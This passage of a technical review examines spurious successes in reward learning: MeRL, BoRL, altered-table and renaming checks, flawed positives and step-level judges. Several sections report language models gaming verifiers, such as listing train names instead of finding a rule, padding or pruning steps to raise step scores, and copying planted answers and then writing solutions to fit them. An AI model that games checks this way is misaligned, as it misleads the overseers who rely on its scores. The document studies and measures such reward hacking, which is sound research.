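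This works because the same parameter controls the agent's behaviour in both mazes. If the agent had memorised a separate route for the training maze, strengthening that route would not change its behaviour in the validation maze, so the weights would receive no signal from it.

### What the features already know

In the maze, the features compare how often words and moves occur. There are 16 features, one for each combination of the four words and four moves. Each is 1 if the word appears in the instruction as often as the move appears in the route, and 0 otherwise. Another 256 features make the same comparison for pairs of words and pairs of moves.

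For "Right Up Up Right", the single counts can detect the route with the extra step to the left and back, because it contains three moves to the right. They cannot detect the scrambled route up, right, right, up, which has the correct number of each move. The pair counts can, if a pair means two neighbours, because "Up Up" occurs once in the text but the scrambled route never goes up twice in a row. The single counts also match the word "Right" with the move up, since each occurs twice, so only instructions with unequal numbers of each word can show which word refers to which move.

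MeRL doesn't learn a separate weight for each pair. It builds the weight for words a and b and moves c and d from the single weights:

w(ab, cd) = c₁ w(a, c) w(b, d) + c₂ w(a, d) w(b, c)

The c₁ term pairs the words and moves in the same order, and the c₂ term pairs them in the opposite order. The agent in this experiment received its instructions backwards, so the c₂ term describes the correct rule. The auxiliary reward has only 18 adjustable numbers: 16 single weights, c₁ and c₂.

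These features encode a lot of human knowledge. They assume that each word stands for a move, that counts should match, and that order is either kept or reversed, though they don't specify what "Right" means or whether to reverse the order. Anyone who knew enough to design them could nearly have written the correct reward by hand. The maze experiment therefore tests whether suitable weights can be found using validation success, and provides little evidence about tasks where nobody knows which features matter.

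Agarwal and colleagues used 11 features for questions about tables. Most measure how many of the names, numbers, dates and column titles mentioned in the question also appear in the program. The others depend on the program's length. The learned reward was higher for shorter programs with more of these matches.

This preference would help with two of the three spurious programs described earlier. The program for the densest tree in India does not include India, and the program for the first "oldest living president" does not use the column of dates whose title matches the question. The preference would not help with the third, because the programs that use "more than 20,000" and "at least 20,000" contain the same number and column and are equally long. All 11 features are therefore identical, so the auxiliary reward cannot have favoured the correct program on that question. The MeRL model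 still wrote the correct one. It may have learned the difference from other questions, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

The preference for short programs can also count against the correct program. For the Indian tree, the correct program has an extra step, so the credit for mentioning India has to outweigh the penalty for length. A designer would struggle to set this balance by hand, which Agarwal and colleagues give as a reason to learn the weights.

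### Exploring widely, then committing

An auxiliary reward can only choose among successes that the search has found. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used one training objective to collect successes and another to train the final policy. They explain the choice with *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

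KL divergence is not symmetric. Let π* be a target policy that spreads nearly all of its probability evenly over the successful trajectories. KL(π* ‖ π) becomes very large if the policy π almost never produces one of the successes, so minimising it pushes π to cover them all. KL(π ‖ π*) becomes large if π often produces failures, but increases only slightly if π leaves out some of the successes.

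Suppose there are two successes and one failure, and the target gives them probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The table compares two imperfect policies, with the lower and therefore better divergence in bold:

| Policy | Probabilities | KL(π* ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ π*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers both successes, often fails | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | **0.46** | 1.18 |
| Commits to one success | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | **0.63** |

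In their blog post, Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the same point by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimizing the divergence in one direction stretches the curve over both peaks, while minimizing it in the other direction places the curve on one.

The direction that covers all successes corresponds to *iterative maximum likelihood* (IML), which trains the policy to imitate every stored success with equal weight, as in the β = 0 rule of Guu and colleagues. The direction that commits corresponds to the usual reinforcement learning objective, expected reward with an entropy bonus, which MAPO uses.

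IML found more successful programs than MAPO did for most questions, and the share of questions with no successful program fell by a few percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues also use this distinction to explain why earlier studies disagreed about which objective was better. IML had done well on tasks where a program had to fit several input-output examples. Few spurious programs can do that, so the main difficulty is finding any successful program, and wide exploration helps.

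The combined method, MAPOX, runs IML first, puts all the successes from IML and MAPO into one memory, and then trains a policy from that memory with MAPO. In this second stage, the policy comes to favor some successes over others, but nothing ensures that these are the purposeful ones. MeRL adds the auxiliary reward at this stage.

### Bayesian optimisation as an alternative

Agarwal and colleagues also tried a method that needs no derivatives, *Bayesian Optimization Reward-Learning* (BoRL). It picks feature weights, keeps only the successes in the memory that score highest under them, trains a policy on those successes, and records the policy's validation accuracy. It then uses a statistical model of all the results so far to choose the next weights to try.

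BoRL can optimise any validation score, including the accuracy of the final answers after beam search, whereas MeRL needs a score it can differentiate. BoRL also searches the whole range of weights, while MeRL makes local adjustments and may get stuck. But BoRL needs a complete training run for every set of weights, which stay fixed during the run, while MeRL can change them as the policy improves. BoRL took 384 trials on WikiSQL, 512 on WikiTableQuestions and 2,064 in the maze, the last being about 20 times the number used to tune the other methods.

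### Results in the maze

Both methods learned from the memory that contained spurious routes as well as the instructed ones. The table gives average success over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Training | Validation mazes | New test mazes | Share of the test gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 73.0% (3.4) | 69.8% (2.5) | 0% |
| BoRL | 75.3% (1.6) | 72.3% (2.2) | 11% |
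| MeRL | 83.0% (3.6) | 74.5% (2.5) | 21% |
| Instructed routes only (oracle) | 95.7% (1.3) | 92.6% (1.0) | 100% |

MeRL gained 4.7 points on the test mazes, which closed about a fifth of the 22.8-point gap to the oracle, so Agarwal and colleagues' statement that it can "bridge the gap" is too generous. The gain is about three times its standard error over the five runs, so it is probably real. BoRL's 2.5 points are less than twice the standard error and could be due to chance.

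On the validation mazes, MeRL closed 44% of the gap, more than twice as much as on the test. Its score fell by 8.5 points from validation to test, compared with about three points for each of the other agents. There are only 60 validation mazes, so MeRL's ten-point gain on them amounts to six mazes. About half of that gain seems to have come from fitting the weights to those particular mazes, even though the auxiliary reward has few adjustable numbers.

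The features can distinguish most spurious routes from the instructed one, so the remaining gap probably has another cause. It may be that MeRL started from a policy already trained on the original reward, which had reached nearly 100% in the training mazes partly by learning spurious routes. Discounting those routes after the policy has learned them may be harder than preventing it from learning them. This is a guess, because the experiment did not include a MeRL agent trained from scratch.

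### Results on questions about tables

On the two table benchmarks, the gains came partly from exploration and partly from the learned reward. The figures are the percentage of test questions answered correctly, averaged over five runs:

| Method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| MAPO (earlier method) | 42.9 | 72.4 |
| MAPOX (wider exploration) | 43.3 | 74.2 |
| MAPOX with BoRL | 43.8 | 74.2 |
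| MAPOX with MeRL | 44.1 | 74.8 |

MeRL beat MAPO, the earlier method, by 1.2 points on WikiTableQuestions and 2.4 points on WikiSQL. The auxiliary reward contributed 0.8 of the 1.2 points on WikiTableQuestions but only 0.6 of the 2.4 points on WikiSQL, where the other 1.8 came from wider exploration. Combining ten models narrowed MeRL's advantage on WikiTableQuestions to 0.6 points (46.9% versus 46.3% for MAPO).

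These scores would not change if the auxiliary reward replaced a spurious program with a correct one that gave the same answer, so the gains may understate how much the programs improved. Agarwal and colleagues give three examples of better programs but do not report how often the programs were correct.

In a control experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the same features would work as well if applied after training. They generated candidate programs for each question with the finished MAPOX policies and chose among them using a learned weighted sum of the features. This lowered accuracy on WikiTableQuestions by 3.0 points. When the ranking also included the policy's probability for each program, accuracy rose by 0.2 points, compared with 0.8 for MeRL.

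The features are harder to use at test time than during training. During training, the answer check has already removed the failures, so the auxiliary reward only has to rank successes. At test time, there is no answer check, so the ranking must also separate right answers from wrong ones. This is difficult because a program can refer to everything in the question and still compute the wrong thing.

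#### A simpler rule did better within months

Later in 2019, Min and colleagues reported 13 points more than MAPO and MeRL on WikiSQL with their hard EM rule, which trains only on the most likely of the successful queries and uses no learned reward. They also used a different network and a small precomputed list of successful queries, and they regard the list as a key ingredient. The gain is several times larger than any from the auxiliary reward, but because of these other differences it doesn't show that an auxiliary reward is useless. Hard EM also did badly on the harder training set of Shao and colleagues.

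#### Where the benchmarks stand now

Newer systems have surpassed the 2019 scores on WikiTableQuestions. *TabTracer* (2026), in which a language model searches through sequences of table operations, reached 85.0% with the open model Qwen3-32B. *MoCA-Agent* (2026), which has several copies of a model dispute each fact before writing a program, reached 81.4% and 83.0% with two open models of about 30 billion parameters each. Even without intermediate steps or tools, the four model configurations in the *TabTracer* experiments scored between 56% and 76%, well above MeRL's 44.1%.

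Pihulski and colleagues (2025) released a cleaned version of the WikiSQL benchmark in *LLMSQL*. The language model DeepSeek-R1 answered 88.4% of its questions without task-specific training, and several models with fewer than 10 billion parameters exceeded 90% after such training. Because the benchmark was cleaned, these figures are not directly comparable with results on the original WikiSQL.

Such systems get most of their ability from pretraining, so they mostly don't have to learn a query language from right and wrong answers. But their scores don't show that a program expresses the question it answers. *MoCA-Agent* reports that its program's output matched its stated answer on 99.36% of WikiTableQuestions, but a spurious program would pass that check too.

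### When validation success identifies the right reward

MeRL is based on the hypothesis that an auxiliary reward is good if it leads to success on validation tasks. But the validation reward has the same defect as the training reward, because the agent receives it for reaching the goal by any route. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this is less harmful in MeRL because the auxiliary reward's weights can affect validation success only indirectly, through an update on the training tasks. If a spurious program works on one validation table by coincidence, training on other tables is unlikely to make it more probable, so it has little influence on the weights.

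This argument covers coincidences that differ from task to task. It fails for a coincidence that the training and validation tasks share, as a change to the small example shows. Suppose the agent's first habit follows the instruction and succeeds on a share s₁ of the validation tasks, while the other habit succeeds on a share s₂. The derivative for the first habit's weight is then 0.0625 × (s₁ − s₂). Three cases give different results:

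| Validation tasks | Following the instruction (s₁) | Other habit (s₂) | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random traps, which a detour avoids 12% of the time | 100% | 12% | +0.055 |
| Open grid, balanced instructions, other habit swaps "Right" and "Up" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Tables usually in date order, but with many unreadable dates | 75% | 80% | −0.003 |

Validation success identifies the right reward in the first case but provides no information in the second, where more validation tasks of the same kind would not help. The cheese maze of Langosco and colleagues is also an example of the second case if the cheese is in the top right corner of every validation maze.

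The numbers in the third case are invented, but the situation is realistic because the tables in WikiTableQuestions come from Wikipedia and are formatted inconsistently. On such tables, a program that takes the first row could succeed more often than one that looks for the earliest date. MeRL would learn to favor the spurious program, and its validation score would rise.

Validation success therefore identifies the right reward only if following the instruction succeeds more often on the validation tasks than the available shortcuts do. The features must also distinguish the two, and the validation set must be large enough that the weights don't overfit it. The maze met the first two conditions reasonably well because its traps were random, but MeRL's large drop from validation to test suggests that 60 mazes were too few.

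### Later methods that learn from held-out performance

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed weighted sum with a reward written by a small language model, the *proposer*, which combines a few hand-made checks into a formula. Each formula is used to train a separate policy on 80% of the training tasks, and the policy's success on the remaining 20% is the proposer's reward. Because the proposer is trained by reinforcement learning, the method avoids differentiating through the policy's training.

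In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the checks cover success and the quality of the steps in the early, middle and late parts of an attempt. The table gives success rates for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Reward | Familiar kinds of task | Two kinds of task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6% | 29.7% |
| Plain average of the checks | 88.1% | 30.5% |
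| Learned formula | 91.0% | 65.0% |

Averaging the checks helped on familiar kinds of task but hardly at all on new ones, while the learned formula more than doubled success on the new ones. The validation tasks were of the same kinds as the training tasks, so a validation set can sometimes be used to find a reward that also works on kinds of task the set doesn't contain. A version of the method that changed the formula during training reached 76.4% success on the new kinds.

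The gains were smaller on math problems, where a right answer is already a fairly reliable signal. The learned formula raised success on the MATH benchmark to 60.5%, from 59.1% with the plain reward, while the plain average of the checks lowered it to 54.9%. Cheng and colleagues also reversed one check so that it penalised correct formatting, and the proposer learned to give it a negative weight.

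Part of the benefit of such a search could come from trying many rewards and keeping the best. With equal search budgets on the GSM8K math benchmark, the trained proposer's best reward led to 79.2% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for random search and 77.2% for GPT-4o, which saw earlier scores but did not train on them. The plain reward led to 75.8%. The search took 64 training runs, with eight formulas in each of eight steps, and people still had to write the checks. Its formulas can also reward failed attempts, which MeRL's auxiliary reward never does.

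*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the two-level idea to language models that learn from people's judgements. An inner loop trains the model on individual tasks, and an outer loop tunes an adjustment to the reward across tasks. A neural network computes the adjustment, an extension Agarwal and colleagues had proposed for their linear formula. A more flexible reward depends less on hand-made features, but it can overfit a small validation set more easily.

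A validation set can also differ deliberately from the training tasks. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots in one physical setting and validated them in 25 others that differed in properties such as mass, friction or gravity. It added a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings and actions to the ordinary reward, and adjusted the weights with an evolutionary search that used only the total score from each validation setting.

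In 100 new settings, the average score of a one-legged hopping robot rose from 622 to 1,674, and scores also rose for the three other robots. Training directly on the validation settings did better than the search for two of the four robots and worse for the other two. It used 50 million training steps, whereas the search could use up to 6,000 short training runs totaling about 490 million steps. The search therefore makes most sense when a developer can see validation scores but cannot train on the validation settings.

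Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not isolate the effect of the reward. At each stage, they kept the policy with the best validation score out of 60, and this selection could improve generalisation even if the reward never changed. They propose repeating the search with the original reward to test this. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem by training a fresh policy on the reward they had found. The robots also received frequent rewards as they moved, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when the only reward is for success at the end.

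## Checking success on altered tasks and checking the steps

MeRL and its successors use success on held-out tasks to work out which successes deserve credit. A more direct approach is to have the verifier check that a solution works on several versions of the same task, or check how the solution reached its result.

### Altered tables

Changing a table can expose a spurious program. Pasupat and Liang generated 30 altered versions of each table by drawing new cells for each column from that column's original cells. If the cells in a column were all different, they shuffled them. Otherwise they drew with replacement, so some values could appear more often and others could disappear. They kept sorted columns sorted and made sure that anything matching words in the question still appeared in the table.

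They then took all the programs that gave the right answer on the original table, ran them on the altered tables, and grouped together those that always agreed. For the question about the last first-place finish, three of the groups gave these answers:

| Group of programs | Original table | First altered table | Second altered table |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-place row furthest down the table | Thailand | China | Finland |
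| First-place row with the longest time | Thailand | Germany | China |
| Another spurious group | Thailand | China | China |

Grouping reduced about 25,000 successful programs per question to an average of 1,237 groups. To find the correct group, people have to answer the question again for some of the altered tables. Answering it for all 30 would be expensive, so Pasupat and Liang chose the five most informative tables.

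Suppose there are Q groups of programs, all equally likely to be correct. A choice of tables sorts them into sets, with the groups in each set giving the same answers on those tables. If |F| is the number of groups in a set F, the uncertainty that remains after labelling is on average:

H = (1/Q) Σ |F| log₂ |F|, summed over all sets F

With 12 groups, the uncertainty starts at log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits. A table on which 11 groups agree and one differs would leave 3.2 bits, because the label will probably rule out only one group. A table that splits the groups into four sets of three would leave 1.6 bits. Pasupat and Liang calculated H for all 142,506 possible choices of five tables for each question.

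#### How many spurious programs this removed

Pasupat and Liang tested the method with perfect labels, which came from correct programs they had written for 252 questions. These labels removed 98.3% of the spurious programs and left a single group for 32.7% of the questions, compared with 22.6% when five tables were chosen at random.

Labels from paid crowd workers removed 92.1% of the spurious programs, but this figure leaves out the questions where the labels also removed every program (11.3% of the 177 tested) or the correct group (9%). Some workers made mistakes or read the question differently, and some altered tables made no sense, such as one where a person died before being born. When Pasupat and Liang allowed a program to disagree with one label, only 3% of questions lost every program, but the labels removed only 78% of the spurious programs.

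Removing 92.1% of spurious programs still leaves many. If a typical question has 25,000 successful programs and about 3,000 of them are correct, roughly 1,700 spurious ones would remain, and the share of correct programs would rise from 12% to about 63%. Pasupat and Liang did not train a parser on the filtered programs, so their results do not show how much filtering would help with new questions.

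The way they altered the tables also limits which spurious programs the method can expose. Of the three that Agarwal and colleagues listed, it could catch only the one that picks the densest tree in the whole table. That program would soon fail, because redrawing the cells would often put the highest density outside India. The program that picks the president in the first row would go undetected, because sorted dates stay sorted. The program that counts languages with more than 20,000 speakers would also go undetected, because the altered cells all come from the original column, which doesn't contain exactly 20,000.

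### Renaming the objects

Altered tasks don't need to be labeled if the alteration leaves the right solution unchanged. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, applied this idea to logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and whether each train goes east or west, and a language model has to find a rule that explains the directions. For example, if a train with a red car goes east and a train with a blue car goes west, a good rule is that trains with a red car go east.

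An ordinary verifier accepts any output that gives every train in the puzzle its correct direction, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. Helff and colleagues therefore renamed the trains and cars, kept their colours and other properties, and checked the same output again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because its names no longer match any train. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes before the renaming and fails after it.

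This test covered 1,000 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. The table shows the models that used shortcuts, along with GPT-5 mini at low reasoning effort. The third column adds the puzzles solved by shortcut to those solved with a real rule, which gives the score under the ordinary check.

| Model | Hardest 250 puzzles: solved with a rule | Hardest 250 puzzles: passed the ordinary check | Shortcuts in all 1,000 puzzles |
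|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 68% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 30% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 77% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 5% | 13 |

On the hardest puzzles, the ordinary check would rank GPT-5 nano first, although the model found a real rule for only 3% of them. Some shortcuts were also hard to recognise. For example, GPT-5's answer to one puzzle looked like a general rule, but its conditions named particular cars.

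Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and other models trained without it used none. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also used no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had longer RLVR training, used 13.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the ordinary check and the other with the renaming check. In the first run, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renaming score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

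Renaming exposes only solutions that depend on names. If every eastbound train happens to have both a red car and a short car, a rule about short cars passes before and after the renaming, even if the puzzle's author intended a rule about red cars. In the question about silver medals, renaming the nations would expose a program that always returns "USA", but not one that picks the nation with the most gold. Redrawing the cells can expose both programs, but it requires new labels.

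Larger test sets for code use the same idea as altered tables, and the paired instructions at a fork apply it by changing the text instead of the world. These checks work best when a solution can be run again on the altered task, as a program or a logical rule can. A written solution to a math problem can't be rerun, so if one number in the problem changes, the model has to write a new solution, and its success or failure is only indirect evidence about the old one.

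### Judging the steps

A judge that reads the solution can check it without an altered task. It could notice that a program uses "more than" where the question has "at least", even if both give the same answer on every table. But the reward then depends on how well the judge recognises faulty reasoning.

*ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the kind of fault a judge has to find. A model asked to count the horses in a photograph missed one horse, described another that wasn't there, and gave the correct total of four.

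#### How common flawed positives are

*FAPO*'s estimate that 20% to 40% of correct responses were flawed positives is approximate because its judge, the language model Qwen3-32B, makes mistakes. On a test set of solutions with known errors, Qwen3-32B found 91% of the flawed positives, and 85% of the solutions it flagged were flawed.

Flawed positives made up a larger share of correct answers on questions the model rarely got right. *FAPO* uses these questions as a stand-in for early training, and the fall in flawed positives described earlier comes from comparing them with questions the model got right more often. In an actual training run of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary RLVR, the share stayed at about 30% while accuracy rose.

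*FAPO* then treated flawed positives as wrong answers, which gave better results on AIME 2024, although improvement was slower at first.

#### Why flawed successes may help at first

A model that can't yet solve a problem properly may learn more from a flawed positive than from no success at all. Suppose 10% of its attempts are sound, 10% are flawed positives and 80% are wrong. About 43% of groups of eight attempts will contain no sound solution. If flawed positives count as wrong, all attempts in those groups earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. If flawed positives earn a reward, the share of groups with no success falls to about 17%.

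A flawed solution may also be partly useful, for example when it uses the right method but misses one step. A maze route with the moves in the wrong order is probably less useful to learn from.

The method in *FAPO* gives a sound solution 1, a wrong answer −1 and a flawed positive 0. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average, so the same reward of 0 can encourage an attempt early in training and discourage it later. The table gives the advantage of a flawed positive in two large groups, one like the example above and one with 60% sound solutions, 20% flawed positives and 20% wrong answers:

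| Reward for a flawed positive | Early: 10% sound, 80% wrong | Later: 60% sound, 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1, like a sound solution | +2.00 | +0.50 |
| 0, as in *FAPO* | +1.09 | −0.50 |
| −1, like a wrong answer | −0.33 | −1.22 |

If flawed positives get a reward of 0, the average reward is the share of sound solutions minus the share of wrong answers. So training starts to discourage flawed positives once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers.

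For a model with 32 billion parameters, this reward raised the average score on six benchmarks from 51.0 to 54.8. The share of flawed positives among correct answers fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test where guessing is easier. Qwen3-32B identified these flawed positives and had also labelled the judge's training data, so the two may miss the same errors. People checked 60 correct answers from each model and found 15 flawed positives with ordinary training and nine with the new reward. This is also a reduction, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

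The helpful phase may also be short. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 with ordinary training and 36.8 when the switch came once there were as many sound attempts as wrong ones. It scored 39.6 when the switch came earlier, with half as many sound attempts as wrong ones.

#### What the judge needs

Running Qwen3-32B on every attempt would be too slow, so *FAPO* trained a smaller judge with four billion parameters. Before this training, the small model flagged 98% of flawed positives, but about three in ten of its flags were mistaken, often because it objected to minor issues such as unsimplified fractions. Its reward during training depended on whether its verdict was right and how closely it located the faulty step, so that guessing "flawed" would not earn the full reward. The trained judge found 91% of flawed positives, and 87.5% of its flags were correct. Using it added less than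 20% to the training time.

A reference solution can also help a judge catch faulty reasoning. Lu and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter judge on responses with a right answer and faulty reasoning. It rejected 50% of them when given only the correct answer and 82% when given a full solution. The test exaggerates the benefit, because they built the test set from responses that the same judge had already rejected when given the full solution. In their training data, such responses made up 8.9% of all attempts. Giving the judge final answers instead of full solutions lowered the trained model's average score on eight benchmarks from 66.7 to 64.7.

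### When step scores become the target

A judge can also score every step instead of looking for a single fault. This provides more detailed feedback but also more ways for the model to earn a high score without reasoning well. *FAPO* tried rewarding the share of steps before the first error. The model learned to write down only the steps it was confident about, and its results improved at first and then stalled.

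Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, found a similar problem when they added the average step score to the reward for a right answer. The model wrote ever longer and more repetitive solutions. They then used the step scores only to select which attempts to train on, a method they call PROF. For each problem, the model makes eight attempts and trains on four, with right and wrong answers balanced as evenly as possible. Among the right answers, PROF keeps those with the highest average step score. Among the wrong ones, it either chooses at random or keeps those with the lowest.

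The table gives average accuracy on five math benchmarks, in per cent:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (GRPO) | 37.2 | 49.9 | 23.6 |
| Step scores added to the reward | 35.3 | 47.3 | 15.7 |
| PROF, filtering right answers only | 40.2 | 50.6 | 25.4 |
| PROF, filtering right and wrong answers | 39.6 | 51.7 | 22.7 |

Adding the step scores to the reward gave worse results than ignoring them in all three models. Filtering only the right answers helped in all three, though by less than a point in the 7-billion-parameter model. This filtering, like MeRL's auxiliary reward, only ranks successes against one another. Filtering the wrong answers as well left the Llama model slightly worse than ordinary training did, possibly because the step scorer came from the Qwen family and scored Llama's mistakes less reliably.

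The filter is only moderately better than random selection at removing flawed reasoning. Ye and colleagues asked Claude, another language model, to check correct responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, and it found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of them. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 65.9% of these flawed responses, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. The filter would therefore reduce the share of flawed responses from 26% to about 18%. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of the correct test answers with PROF and 8% with ordinary GRPO.

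Filtering more heavily with PROF raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. Ye and colleagues always trained on four attempts per problem, but had PROF select them from pools of four to 16. With a pool of four there is nothing to filter, while with 16 the step scores determine which three-quarters to discard. When PROF filtered only right answers, accuracy did not decline until the pool exceeded 12. Selection therefore optimises the step scores less strongly than direct reward does, but the model can still learn whatever the scorer wrongly rates highly.

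One problem is that step scorers often learn from the same signal they are supposed to correct. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people rate the reasoning in a model's solutions, with the help of automatic checks, and compared these ratings with the scores from two step scorers. The scores followed the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. Lucky guesses scored about as well as sound solutions, and sound reasoning with a slip at the end scored about as badly as complete failures. Wang and colleagues note that developers usually train such scorers on solutions sorted by whether their final answers are correct.

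Their own reward combines the two approaches, because it tests each step by altering something. After a step, they slightly change the model's internal state in several ways and measure how far the probabilities of its possible answers move. If D is the distance between the original and altered probabilities, the step's stability is:

Stability = average of e^(−D²/τ) over all the alterations

The constant τ determines how quickly the score falls as D grows. A second term penalises steps whose internal representation fades when altered, because an empty step would also be stable. The alterations change the network's state, not the problem, so they do not directly test whether the reasoning would work on another problem. A model that has already settled on an answer for a bad reason might also give very stable answers.

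### Early commitment to an answer

A model that becomes certain of its answer early may be taking a shortcut. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that take shortcuts settle on an answer sooner than models that work it out. In one experiment, each math question was numbered with its correct answer. Models trained by RLVR learned to copy the number and then write a plausible solution to fit it. Their performance dropped when the researchers removed the numbers.

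Zhang and colleagues interrupt the model after each step and make it begin its answer. If the model gives probability p(i) to each possible next token i, its commitment at that point is:

C = Σ p(i) log p(i), summed over all tokens i

Commitment is negative entropy, so it is highest when one token has nearly all the probability. The researchers add it up over the whole solution, so a model that was certain from the start gets a high total.

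A solution counted as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint but wrong when the task was altered to remove it. In the experiment with question numbers, the small model Qwen2.5-3B usually showed more commitment in shortcuts than in honest solutions. Given one of each, the method ranked the shortcut higher about 87% of the time in math and 77% in code. These figures were lower, at 78% and 64%, when the prompt openly attributed the answer to a professor. GPT-4o, which read only the written reasoning, detected shortcuts less well in all these cases.

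The method could also help reward models judge responses. Two leading reward models often accepted shortcut solutions because they can read only the text. Attaching a warning to suspicious responses made the models favour honest solutions more often, and a warning written as a plain sentence worked better than one given as a percentage.

These experiments used difficult math questions, models with three to four billion parameters, and shortcuts that the researchers had planted. Early commitment would be a less reliable sign of a shortcut on easy questions, which a capable model may solve immediately without one. Zhang and colleagues did not use the measure as a training reward. If they had, the models might have learned to appear uncertain for longer while still using the shortcut.

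### Step-level rewards for agents on unseen tasks

Most of this evidence comes from math problems. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) explains that step-level rewards are harder to build for agents that act in an environment. The usual way to estimate a step's value is to return to that step and finish the attempt from there many times. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't go back, and its attempts may run to hundreds of actions.

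Tests on new tasks are also often fairly easy. For example, *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained a step scorer for ALFWorld's household tasks and tested its agent on the benchmark's official set of new games. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) warns that these games closely resemble the training tasks because they belong to the same six types.

Leaving whole kinds of task out of training makes for a harder test. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on four of six kinds of task succeeded on only 58.1% of tasks of one remaining kind and 36.0% of the other. An agent that learned to explore over several attempts did better on both. Exploration may also explain a result in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), where the new agent's lead over an existing method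 roughly doubled in unseen scenes, to about 12 percentage points, or about 15 of the test's 128 attempts. When the new agent failed, it kept exploring instead of repeating itself.

The best evidence that judging steps can help on new kinds of task is still the ALFWorld experiment by Cheng and colleagues. In that experiment, the step checks helped a great deal when the reward combined them with a learned formula, but hardly at all when it used a plain average.
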